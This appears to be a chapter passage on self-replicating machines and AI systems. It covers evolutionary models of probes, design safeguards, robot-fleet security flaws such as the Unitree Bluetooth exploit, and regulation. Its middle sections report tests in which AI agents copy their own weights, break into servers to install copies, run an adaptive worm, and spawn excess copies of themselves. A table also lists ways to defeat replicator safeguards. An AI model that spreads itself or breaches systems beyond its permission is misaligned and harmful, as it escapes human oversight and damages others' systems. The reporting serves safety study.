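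A programmer who tested one of these parasites on its own would conclude that it was broken, because it could multiply only when the right programs were around it, and those programs kept changing. Testing machines one at a time, however carefully, would miss abilities that depend on the other machines present.

A machine can also become a parasite easily, without anyone inventing anything, because it may only need to lose something. If robots on the Moon each carry a small furnace, a copying error could leave the furnace out of the plans for a new robot. If that robot can take finished metal from its neighbours' stores, it can do without a furnace, and it is lighter and quicker to build than they are.

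But Tierra was unusually well suited to producing surprises. Ray deliberately added mutations, and the programs could use each other's code. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, he reasoned that evolving machine code should be able to generate any level of complexity, because instructions like his can in principle carry out any computation. This argument doesn't show how long that would take. Copying a few dozen instructions also uses almost no resources, whereas every failed robot wastes motors and metal.

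### Probes that eat other probes

Physical replicators could interact even more directly, because one machine is a convenient store of refined material for another. Some scientists have suggested that mutant probes would turn on the others and eat so many that we would never notice them. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this with equations that biologists use for foxes and rabbits. If *R* is the number of ordinary probes at a star and *P* the number of predators, in thousands, then

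rate of change of *R* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *aRP*

rate of change of *P* = *eRP* − *mP*

Ordinary probes multiply at a rate *b* until they approach *K*, the most that the star's resources can support, and predators destroy them at a rate set by *a*. Predators multiply by eating ordinary probes, at a rate set by *e*, and otherwise die off at a rate set by *m*. If *K* is unlimited, the two populations rise and fall in a cycle that takes 8.6 million years with Forgan's numbers. If *K* is 20, the swings die away and the populations settle at about 1,000 ordinary probes and 430 predators.

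Forgan ran the model on a network of 500 stars, with probes travelling between neighbouring stars. When conditions were the same everywhere, the total numbers of probes settled down. When some stars allowed faster copying than others, the totals kept fluctuating. But many ordinary probes survived in every case, so Forgan concluded that predators do not explain why we haven't seen any probes.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought Forgan had overlooked an important difference between predatory probes and foxes, which starve without rabbits. A mutant probe could presumably still mine asteroids as its ancestors did, so the paper adds a term *gP* to the predators' growth. If *g* is larger than *m*, predators increase even when they have nothing to hunt. Once *P* exceeds roughly *b*/*a*, they destroy ordinary probes faster than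 these can multiply, and the originals die out. In one worked example, this happens even though the predators would copy themselves more slowly than the originals if each kind lived alone.

Some of the original probes may escape a predator that appears later. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that the original probes spread out from their home star in all directions at full speed. The predator starts a smaller circle inside theirs and has to stop to replicate, so it cannot catch them everywhere. If it replicated less often, it might overtake them, but only in one direction.

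None of these models can predict what real probes would do, because every rate in them is a guess. They do show that it is easier to forecast how many machines there will be than which kinds. Whether the original design survives or dies out depends on adding one term to the equations, but in Chen and colleagues' model the total grows exponentially whichever kind wins. The total may be all that matters to somebody worried about robots using up a planet's resources, but it won't reassure somebody who was relying on the originals to leave cities alone.

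### Can engineers rule out evolution?

Engineers could avoid much of this unpredictability by designing machines that can't evolve. Living things descend from a long line of ancestors that survived mutation, and their design tolerates small changes, but a machine's design doesn't have to. Freitas and Merkle list inability to evolve among the requirements for an acceptable molecular assembler, meaning that the design should leave no room for new structures or abilities to develop from within. One way to achieve this is to design the machine so that almost any change stops it from copying itself.

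This would help a great deal even if copying were imperfect. If only one altered copy in a million could still replicate, the 1,100 copying errors in 40 doublings would have about a 1 in 900 chance of producing one that could. Random changes already nearly always break normal programs, which is why Ray had to design a special set of instructions for Tierra.

Sitaker's personal note *Approaches to limiting self-replication* (2016) adds that biology is a misleading guide because of its scale. An animal has trillions of cells, most of which can multiply, so cancer has hundreds of trillions of chances to start. He estimates that the risk falls by a factor of about a quadrillion if the smallest self-copying machine is a metre across instead of the size of a cell. His figure compares volumes and is only a rough guide, but having fewer copies certainly reduces the chances for error.

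The reply has two weaknesses. First, as von Neumann saw, an error can change what a machine does without affecting the part that copies it, so a design is safe only if a change *anywhere* stops replication. Second, customers want robots that keep working with a worn gear or a faulty sensor, and engineers who build in that tolerance may also make it easier for an altered robot to keep working. They can try to design a robot that tolerates damage but fails if its instructions change, but that takes deliberate effort, and nobody has yet had to prove it on a working replicator.

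### Robots that learn

A learning robot can change its behaviour without any copying error. Its plans stay the same, but experience changes its memory or software, making them different from those of the robot next to it.

A robot passes on everything it has learned if it copies its current software into each new robot. If it installs the manufacturer's original software instead, that learning doesn't carry over to the next generation. A company would have an obvious reason to copy the current software, because new robots would arrive already trained.

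The engineers' reply does not hold for learned behaviour. A fragile design can filter out random changes because most of them harm the robot's ability to work. Learning, however, keeps the changes that help a robot do something, so a robot that has learned a bad habit usually still works and can still build a copy. Comparing the copy with its parent would not reveal the habit, since the two would match perfectly. Engineers would have to check whether they still approved of the parent's behaviour.

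Robots that exchange information can spread a habit without reproducing. Many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after sharing messages, and METR's account of the attack doesn't depend on a copying error. These agents were programs without bodies, so they are only a partial guide to robots, but a company could connect its robots in the same way.

Exact copying can make matters worse, because identical machines have the same weaknesses. Morris's worm could infect only two families of computer, Suns and VAXes, but the internet had thousands of them with the same flaws. If 10,000 identical robots each work 6,000 hours a year, a situation that arises once in a million hours of work will arise about 60 times a year. If all the robots respond to it wrongly, testing a few of them for 1,000 hours each would probably not reveal the problem.

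## Can a robot's software spread when its body cannot?

Software can spread from robot to robot even if no robot can build another. Security researchers have found flaws in robots from the Chinese company Unitree that could let one hacked robot take over others nearby. Some AI systems can also copy themselves to another computer, at least in tests where researchers removed most of the obstacles.

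Building a robot's body takes metal, motors, chips and a supply chain to deliver them, while a program can spread to any compatible computer it can access. In von Neumann's terms, other robots already supply the workshop, so the program has to copy only the instructions. The Morris worm copied itself to thousands of computers in 1988 without any AI.

A program that spreads through 1,000 cleaning robots may change how all of them behave, but it doesn't add any robots. It stops spreading when it runs out of compatible machines, whereas a population of self-replicating robots could keep growing for as long as it had materials.

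### Tests of AI systems that copy themselves

An AI system has more to copy than a computer worm does. A working copy needs the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training), the program that lets the model operate a computer, and hardware powerful enough to run both.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested this possibility with two models whose weights anyone can download. They told each system to replicate itself and then left it alone. The system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five. In one failed trial, a system identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down its own model.

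The researchers had supplied nearly everything the copy needed. It only had to run on the same machine as the original, whose eight high-end processors were enough for two full systems. The researchers had also seen a system copy itself between two less powerful computers, but moved the main trials to an isolated machine for safety.

The same group then tested 32 systems, with ten trials each, and reported that 11 of them copied themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 per cent at that size to 70 per cent at 123 billion parameters. The systems had to move their files to a target device and install missing software there, but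 they already had access to that device.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tests the skills software would need to spread, using a set of 20 tasks called RepliBench. One task is to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another is to buy computing time. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

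A model that scores 60 per cent on separate tasks would complete four such tasks in a row only about 13 per cent of the time, with one attempt at each, so the score doesn't measure how often it could copy itself. The models were also weakest at the later steps, which were starting a copy on a new computer and keeping access to it.

In the tests described so far, the researchers told the systems what to do. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 model variants without mentioning copying. Each model ran a service on a group of computers and had to keep it available while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. Eighteen variants started extra copies in at least some runs, but most of them put the copies where the same process would shut them down too. Only seven ever solved the problem by setting up a separate service. The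 most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 70 per cent of runs.

This result supports Omohundro's argument that a machine may copy itself to finish some other task. But it is weak evidence of a dangerous accident, because the models had permission to start new copies and a human operator might have done the same. The wasteful copying is more worrying. Gemini 2.5 Flash had more than three copies running in 80 per cent of its runs but completed the task in only 20 per cent. Someone who asks a machine to keep a service running may not think to limit the number of copies.

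### Breaking into the next computer

Palisade Research tested whether models could also get into a computer without permission, a step the Fudan studies had left out. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a server and install a working AI system on it. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier.

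Neither Claude model copied itself, however. Their weights are on Anthropic's servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Among the models that copied their own weights, the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B had the highest success rate, at 33 per cent. In a separate demonstration, it broke into three servers in turn, with each new copy attacking the next server. The chain started in Canada and passed through the United States and Finland to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

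One successful chain shows that software can spread from computer to computer, but not that it can do so reliably. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts against its first target, and in 9 and 6 per cent against different targets later in the chain. At 6 per cent, a copy would have to attack about 17 computers on average to leave one successor. If each copy could attack only ten before somebody shut it down, the number of copies would fall.

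Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 machines for a week, and repeated this 15 times. On average, it copied itself to about 20 machines, or 62 per cent of the network, and the longest line of copies reached seven generations. Patching one flaw would not have stopped the worm, because it generated a different attack for each machine.

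### Would the copies survive?

Copying files in a prepared environment is easier than surviving in the real world, where a program would have to find suitable computers, get past their defences and stay unnoticed. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, said that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". He expected far less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

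Air and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Each of their servers had one deliberate weakness that was fairly easy to exploit and none of the usual defences, and the researchers named the target in advance. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough. The larger Qwen model's files totalled about 119 gigabytes (GB), and O'Reilly compared moving that much data to swinging a ball and chain around a china shop.

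The table shows how much help each test provided.

| Test | Told to copy itself? | What the researchers supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | A machine with room for two systems | Up to 9 successes in 10 trials |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | An accessible target with basic software | 11 of 32 systems succeeded |
| AISI, 2025 | No, separate skills only | Simplified tasks | Over 60% on 11 tasks |
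| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | No | Permission to start new copies | Up to 70% completed the task |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | A named, weakly protected server | Up to 81%, or 33% with own weights |
| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | 33 machines with planted weaknesses | Copies on 62% of machines |

These systems are in a similar position to the Cornell cubes, which could copy themselves only while somebody supplied the difficult parts. But the parts that software needs may already be available, because badly protected computers are common, unlike loose motors and chips. The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents got into dozens of real servers, also suggests that defences sometimes fail in practice.

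None of this shows that an AI system would try to spread without a reason. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI cautions that even a perfect RepliBench score would not mean a model could replicate in reality or would attempt it spontaneously. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests.

### What fits inside a robot

A robot is a harder target for a large AI system than a server, because its computer has to be small and run on a battery. The memory that a model needs is roughly

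memory in GB = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, or 13.5 GB if compressed to 4 bits. Suppose a robot has 16 GB of memory and uses 8 GB to see, walk and balance. Even the compressed model would fit only if it replaced the software that lets the robot walk.

The model can run outside the robot, though. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the worm also spread to small devices that could not run its model. Copies on those devices sent their queries to a model on a more powerful machine that the worm had already taken over. The model is a vitamin part for such a copy, which can no longer plan new attacks if somebody cuts the connection.

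Smaller models may also become good enough to copy themselves without help. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could replicate in Anthropic's tests but struggled to complete the whole process. Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) reports the company's forecast that cheap models may be months away from spreading on their own across devices such as smart TVs and ovens. If a smart oven could run such a model, a humanoid robot probably could too.

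A harmful program may not need an AI model. A very small file could be enough to switch off a robot's collision detection. At an illustrative Bluetooth speed of one megabit per second, one robot could send another a one-megabyte program in eight seconds. The compressed 27-billion-parameter model would take 30 hours, and the 119 GB of files from Palisade's test would take 11 days.

### The Unitree flaws

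In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that could let a hacked Unitree robot take over others within Bluetooth range. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1 as affected. As far as the magazine knew, this was the first major public hack of a commercial humanoid.

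The flaw came from the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect a new robot to Wi-Fi. Unitree had built the same secret keys into its robots, so anyone who learned them could pose as an owner. The robots also didn't check the Wi-Fi settings they received, so an attacker could insert commands. The flaw affected several models because all Unitree models use software derived from the same original code, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027*, the official record of the flaw.

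The robots needed Bluetooth for setup, and a hacked robot could use the same radio to infect its neighbours. This is a better example of an accidental ability to spread than any of the AI tests, because the designers were only trying to make setup easier for customers.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. After they published their findings, Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that any real spread would depend on how owners set up and update their robots.

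*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes another route, found the following year. Olivier Laflamme took full control of a G1 and showed that it could attack other G1s nearby. One weakness was in Unitree's online service, which would unlock a robot's key for any customer without checking who owned the robot. Unitree handled this report much better, correcting the online service within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000, but the faults inside the robots will take longer to fix.

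Laflamme tested only two robots in one room, so his work doesn't show how far an infection would spread. A robot alone in a house has no neighbours to infect, while dozens in a warehouse might all be within range. Suppose each hacked robot would infect four others before somebody repaired it. If more than three-quarters of the robots had the fix, each hacked robot would infect fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak would die out.

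### One update or 10,000 new robots

The fastest way to change many robots is probably through the system their maker already uses to update them. Suppose an attacker gets a harmful update into that system, and 10,000 robots install it. The table compares this with building 10,000 G1 robots, which cost about $20,000 and weigh about 40 kilograms each, according to Paganini. It uses invented figures for the update, which is 5 GB, costs 5 cents per gigabyte to deliver, and comes from a server that sends 10 gigabits per second.

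| | Building 10,000 robots | Updating 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | About 400 tonnes of finished robots | None |
| Cost | $200 million at the retail price | $2,500, plus the cost of the break-in |
| Time | A year at the planned capacity of UBTECH's plant | About 11 hours |
| Robots added | 10,000 | None |

Building the robots by self-replication would take even longer. One robot needs about 13.3 doublings to become 10,000, which would take about six years at the doubling time of five and a half months in the earlier example.

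The update doesn't replicate either. It comes from one central source, like the products of Templeton's factory, and has the same advantage. If a program spread from robot to robot and the number infected doubled every hour, it would need at least 13 hours to take over all 10,000, even if every infected robot always had an uninfected neighbour. The central server can update robots in separate cities as easily as neighbouring ones. An attacker who controlled the updates would have little reason to write software that copies itself.

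A company could also send out a dangerous update by mistake. It can undo the mistake with another update if the robots still accept updates. Makris warned that an attacker could stop a hacked robot from installing new software. Somebody would then have to repair each robot in person. At half an hour each, 10,000 repairs would take 5,000 hours.

People can still physically reach a robot, unlike a program hidden on a distant server, so they can see it, switch it off or wait for its battery to run down. Switching it off may be dangerous if it is strong and moving, and stopping robots in thousands of private homes may take much longer.

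A software update could lead to more robots only if the fleet could already assemble copies from ready-made modules and lacked just the plans. Even then, doubling a fleet of 10,000 robots would require another 10,000 sets of motors, joints and computers, which the update can't supply.

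## Which design choices would keep a replicating machine under control?

The best protection against an accident is to make every copy depend on something that people supply, such as instructions, parts or fuel. If people stop the supply, the copying stops, whatever has gone wrong inside the machines. But no built-in safeguard can stop somebody from designing a replicator without it, so protection against misuse has to come mainly from laws, monitoring and control of supplies. There appears to be no binding law written for machines that physically copy themselves.

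Many of the proposed safeguards appear in the Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code for nanotechnology. Most would also work for larger robots, though not always as well.

### Instructions from outside

In a *broadcast architecture*, a machine stores no plan of itself and needs outside instructions for each step. Freitas and Merkle describe a central computer that sends simple commands to many constructors at once. The constructors stop building when the commands stop. Similarly, the nucleus of a living cell sends messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins without storing the plans for them.

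In von Neumann's terms, a broadcast design keeps the instructions I(D) out of the workshop D. This prevents a robot that can assemble almost anything from accidentally having its own plans in memory. Sitaker notes that a person could halt all the machines by pressing an emergency stop button on the transmitter. A company might choose this design even without safety in mind, because it makes the machines simpler and lets the owner switch them all to a new product.

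The main weakness of transmitting building instructions to a robot is that the robot could store them, since memory is inexpensive. Molecular constructors may have no room for a computer, but a walking robot needs one, and by the time it had built one copy, that computer could have recorded the whole plan. Distance is another problem. A command from Earth takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so the transmitter would have to be on Mars, far from the people who might need to switch it off.

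Anyone who took over the transmitter would also control every machine at once. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) suggests encrypting the broadcast, which would make it harder for an outsider to send false commands.

### Parts and fuel that nature doesn't supply

A designer can also make a replicator depend on a vitamin part, which it cannot make itself, or on an artificial fuel, neither of which exists in nature. Even a machine that escaped with complete plans would then run out of the part or fuel. Freitas and Merkle consider their design, which has robot arms on facing surfaces, very safe because it combines this dependence with broadcast instructions.

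Experiments with bacteria show how dependence on a supplied ingredient can fail as a safeguard. In *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* (2015), Gallagher, Patel and colleagues removed two genes that *E. coli* needs to make the vitamin biotin. In a liquid with known ingredients, the bacteria grew only with added biotin. In liquids based on blood or soil, they grew without added biotin because their surroundings made up for the missing genes. The team then made essential genes depend on synthetic chemicals, and those bacteria did not grow in blood or soil.

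For a robot, an ordinary microchip is more like biotin than like the synthetic chemicals, because it is very hard to make but easy to find wherever people live, in discarded phones, cars and other robots. A controller that needs a key from its manufacturer to start would be a better choice. Sitaker suggests the simpler step of having a person fit a fuse in each finished robot.

Cost-cutting could gradually remove this safeguard, as at the mine on the Moon, because a company can no longer withhold a part once it learns to make that part on site. To keep the safeguard, the company would have to choose not to make some parts on site and keep paying to ship them in.

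### Plans that one error ruins

If a machine has to carry its own plans, the Guidelines recommend encrypting them so that any copying error scrambles them. In an unencrypted file, one wrong symbol might turn a 5-centimetre part into a 6-centimetre part, and the copy might still work. With suitable encryption, the same error turns the decrypted plans into nonsense that the machine can't build from.

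The machine can also check its file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. It recalculates the number before it builds, and stops if the result doesn't match. Freitas and Merkle suggest that the machine could also mark itself for disposal or self-destruct. With a 64-bit checksum, a randomly altered file has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of passing.

Neither method detects the faults that copies inherit through inaccurate tools. Freitas and Merkle quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without changing DNA. The checksum would match in every generation, so someone would still have to measure the robots against an outside standard.

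Freitas and Merkle also prefer plans that take the form of a blueprint of the finished machine rather than a recipe of building steps. A change to an early step in a recipe can alter everything that follows, which gives evolution more variation to act on.

### Limits on copies, records and movement

A generation limit works like a countdown. Suppose the first machine starts with the number 10. Each time a machine copies itself, it lowers its number by one and gives the copy the same number. A machine at zero can't copy itself, so the population stops at 1,024. But the counter is stored in memory, and an error that flips one binary digit can turn 10 into 1,034. A checksum on the plans won't catch this, because the counter has to change during normal use.

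The Guidelines also suggest programming machines to stop working on a set date. Limiting each machine's lifetime is not enough, since machines that each last five years and make one copy a year will keep growing in number. A single stop date for all the machines and their copies would end the population, provided that every clock worked. But an owner with 1,000 useful robots would be strongly tempted to change the date.

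An audit trail records each machine's parent and when and where the parent built it. This helps people find the relatives of a faulty machine, though it can't prevent copying. Since a faulty machine might also stop keeping records, somebody should compare the records with an independent count. For example, if a supplier has shipped 1,000 controllers, the records list 940 robots and the storeroom holds 20 spares, then 40 controllers are unaccounted for.

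A self-replicating factory that is fixed in place is safer than a machine that forages, because it cannot travel to new materials. However, it can still build a machine that moves, and its owner can transport the factory itself. The Guidelines also recommend routing control signals through the whole device, so that no part works once removed.

Sitaker also proposes two kinds of robot, each able to build only the other kind. An owner with only one kind could make as many of the other as needed without starting exponential growth. This protection fails if both kinds are in the same place with plans and materials, because together they can replicate.

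### When three safeguards fail together

Suppose a replicator has three safeguards, and each fails in one copy out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same copy is

(1/10,000)³ = 1 in a trillion

A population that makes a trillion copies would then produce, on average, one machine with no safeguards, and the chance of producing at least one would be about 63 per cent. A trillion bacterium-sized machines would weigh about a gram, so this could happen quickly. A trillion 60-kilogram robots would weigh 60 billion tonnes. For a more realistic 10 million robots, the chance of producing at least one without safeguards would be about 1 in 100,000.

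That figure holds only if the failures are independent. Suppose all three safeguards run on the same computer, and one copy in a million has a fault that disables the safety software but leaves everything else working. A trillion copies would then include about a million with no safeguards, and 10 million copies would include about ten.

Gallagher and colleagues found what looks like a flaw shared by two safeguards in their bacteria. With one essential gene under chemical control, about one cell in a million escaped. Controlling a second gene of the same type brought no improvement. Escaped cells repeatedly had mutations at one spot in the gene for LacI, a protein that helps keep the switches off. If both switches relied on LacI, one mutation could have released them both. Combining different kinds of safeguard worked much better. When the team added an enzyme that cuts up the cell's DNA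 unless a synthetic chemical is present, fewer than 1.3 cells in a trillion escaped.

*Reprogramming secretion systems in Klebsiella quasipneumoniae* warns against getting a figure like that by multiplying escape rates measured in different organisms and with different tests. Even a tiny escape rate may be too high for a large population. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) suggests a limit of one escape in 100 million cells, according to *Biocontainment efficacy redefined*. *Preparing synthetic biology for the world* calculates that this would still allow up to about 1,000 survivors in a two-litre bottle.

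The calculation so far also assumes that all the safeguards have to fail in the same copy. If copies inherit a failure, a family of machines can lose its safeguards one at a time over many generations. The table compares the results after 40 doublings, when there are about 1.1 trillion machines.

| Assumption | Machines with no safeguards |
|---|---|
| Independent failures that copies do not inherit | About 1 |
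| Independent failures that copies inherit | About 9,500 |
| A shared flaw in one copy per million, not inherited | About 1.1 million |

Protecting the plans is especially valuable because it also protects the other safeguards. If machines can't build from altered plans, a copying error can't produce a line of machines without the generation counter.

### Why selection favours copies that escape

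A machine that keeps running after losing a safeguard can usually make more copies than one whose safeguard still works. In the generation-limit example, 1,023 of the 1,024 machines stop copying after ten rounds. If the remaining machine has a broken counter and its copies inherit the fault, it will have about a million descendants after another 20 rounds. This can happen without the machines having a goal, because those without a working limit keep copying.

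A safeguard that only slows copying creates the same pressure more gradually. *Safety by design* notes that even a slight advantage can matter in microbes because they multiply quickly. One of Gallagher and colleagues' safeguarded strains grew about 8 per cent less well than its ancestor when both had the chemicals the safeguard requires. If that means it doubles 92 times while its ancestor doubles 100 times, it falls behind by a factor of 256.

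But the escaped bacteria did not always take over. When the researchers withheld the chemicals and mixed the strain with its unmodified ancestor, the share of escaped cells fell a hundredfold in 60 hours. An escaped machine outcompetes relatives whose safeguard still works, but it may lose to other competitors. Bacteria face such competitors almost everywhere, whereas an escaped robot on the Moon might have none.

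Selection is least dangerous when a machine could escape control only by gaining a new ability. A machine can escape a generation limit if its counter breaks, but a robot that can't make chips would need a chip plant, which no broken part can give it. A controller that waits for a manufacturer's key is a weaker safeguard than an inability to make controllers, because the part that checks the key might break. The switches in the bacteria could also fail in this way.

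### Protection against misuse

Someone who wants to misuse a replicator can look for the weakest safeguard and attack it directly, without waiting for a random error.

| Safeguard | How somebody could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Broadcast instructions | Record them, or take over the transmitter |
| Vitamin parts or fuel | Stockpile them, or find another supplier |
| Encrypted plans | Steal the key, or draw up new plans |
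| Generation limit or final date | Reset the counter or the clock |
| Audit trail | Forge the records |
| Immobility | Fit wheels |

Calculations of random failure are almost useless for estimating the risk of a deliberate attack. An attacker who can reset one counter can probably reset them all, so the safeguards are no longer independent. Jacobstein accepts that a determined and sophisticated opponent could get round most guidelines and built-in controls. He therefore adds a second layer of defence, with monitoring and machines that find and disable hostile replicators.

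Built-in safeguards can still make misuse harder. Most people who want to abuse a machine did not design it and may not be able to replace its plans. If the machine depends on a scarce part, the authorities can also monitor orders for that part, since an order for 10,000 controllers is easier to notice than a copied file.

### The Foresight Guidelines

The Guidelines began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, whose participants included Drexler and Merkle. Their central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They also discourage letting replicators evolve, and call for error-free copying of instructions and a way to trace every replicating system. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the Guidelines, report that Dyson thought the rules might be "a bit too cautious" but that people could relax them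 later.

Freitas and Merkle turned these rules into requirements for an "inherently safe" replicator. It should work by broadcast, be unable to evolve, and not compete with living things for resources. Their proposed assembler would be fed simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene, so it would not need living things as raw material. The word "inherently" is too strong, though. Jacobstein admits that no technology is completely safe, and uses the phrase only to compare such designs with replicators that lack several layers of controls.

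The model for the Guidelines was the NIH's rules for genetic engineering, which relied heavily on scientists regulating themselves. Jacobstein reports that privately funded researchers kept submitting their plans for review even though they didn't have to. This is encouraging, but it is evidence only about people who want to be responsible. The Guidelines are also meant to give companies a financial reason to comply, through cheaper insurance. When Jacobstein's group consulted Joy in 2000, he suggested requiring developers to have insurance.

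Zyvex, a nanotechnology company where Merkle and Freitas worked, became the first corporate supporter that year. The 2006 version of the Guidelines asks companies and governments to score their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein hoped the Guidelines would eventually become specific enough to base a law on.

### A ban on some machines or on the research

Freitas wanted governments to go further, and in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) he called for an immediate international moratorium on building autonomous foraging replicators out of non-biological hardware. He exempted computer simulations because he thought they were essential preparation, and genetically engineered organisms because the NIH rules already covered them. Phoenix and Drexler wrote in 2004 that building anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited".

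Freitas and Merkle support a ban of this narrow kind, with lighter rules for safer machines. They compare this approach to explosives law, under which anyone can buy a highway flare but only a few governments may have nuclear weapons. A factory that needs refined chemicals and outside instructions would be regulated more like the flare.

Joy argued that banning particular machines was not enough and that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies altogether. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama joined his call for a moratorium. Hughes (2007) reports in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the campaign group ETC wanted to halt all nanotechnology research until researchers had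 dealt with the safety issues.

Freitas and Merkle replied that giving up the research would make the world more dangerous. They expected some groups to continue in secret, while the responsible groups that would have developed defences obeyed the ban. Jacobstein likewise argues that a ban that is 99.99 per cent effective still leaves the 0.01 per cent who ignore it. One successful group might be enough to create the danger, because its machines could multiply.

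Joy answered that the proposed defences were themselves "outlandishly dangerous". Freitas's own designs show why Joy might think so. To remove replicating dust from the air, Freitas imagined releasing 88 kilograms of tiny robots from each of a million sites to sweep the whole atmosphere with a fine net in about a day. These robots would not replicate, which removes one danger, but a government would have to trust them to recognise their targets everywhere on Earth, including inside the lungs of birds.

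Defence also depends on having enough time to respond. In the dust scenario, the replicators block sunlight completely about three and a half hours after dimming it by a detectable 1 per cent. Freitas thought better dust monitors might find them much earlier, and the defenders he proposed would already be in position. Joy later moved towards this view, saying in 2003 that "the good guys" needed a head start.

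Freitas and Merkle quote a historical argument against bans from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Britain restricted private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and German missiles later hit London. This is weak evidence, because nearly 70 years passed in between and many other things affected which country built missiles first.

Jacobstein thinks controls on nuclear weapons have partly worked because the raw materials are scarce, whereas molecular machines could be built from carbon. Large robots are more like nuclear weapons in this respect, since they need chips, motors and precision gears that relatively few factories make. A ban on foraging robots would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on microscopic replicators, at least until robots could make those parts themselves.

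### What the law covers now

The best-known principle on self-replicating AI comes from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. It calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that can improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. The principle could apply to robots, but it is voluntary.

Later statements have mostly been about software. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Two months later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union (EU), meeting in Seoul, named autonomous replication without human permission as a possible source of severe risk. Neither statement is binding, but the EU's AI Act is. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce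 serious risks. Its preamble mentions models that copy themselves but not robots that build robots.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning that their behaviour can change after they leave the factory. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct them at all times. A cleaning robot that began to assemble other robots would be acting outside its task. But this rule would not forbid a robot from building a copy of itself if its manufacturer had defined its task as assembling robots.

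Every copy would presumably have to meet the regulation's safety requirements too, because the regulation also applies to machines people make for their own use. Somebody would have to take legal responsibility for each new robot, because a robot can't. This could slow down a company that obeys the law, although the rule was not written with replicators in mind.

Robot safety standards deal with more immediate dangers than replication. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, received a major revision in 2025. It aims to prevent injuries through measures such as guards, speed limits and protective stops, but sets no limit on what a robot may build. Installers must assess the risks of each robot's particular job, which is difficult if the robot can later change what it does.

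In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a review of possible safety standards for self-replicating machines and their release into nature. According to Freitas and Merkle, however, the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

International treaties leave similar gaps. Jacobstein warned in 2006 that existing arms-control treaties might not cover weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. A company would therefore need its government's permission to send a replicator to the Moon, but the treaty does not specify whether that permission would cover the machine's descendants.
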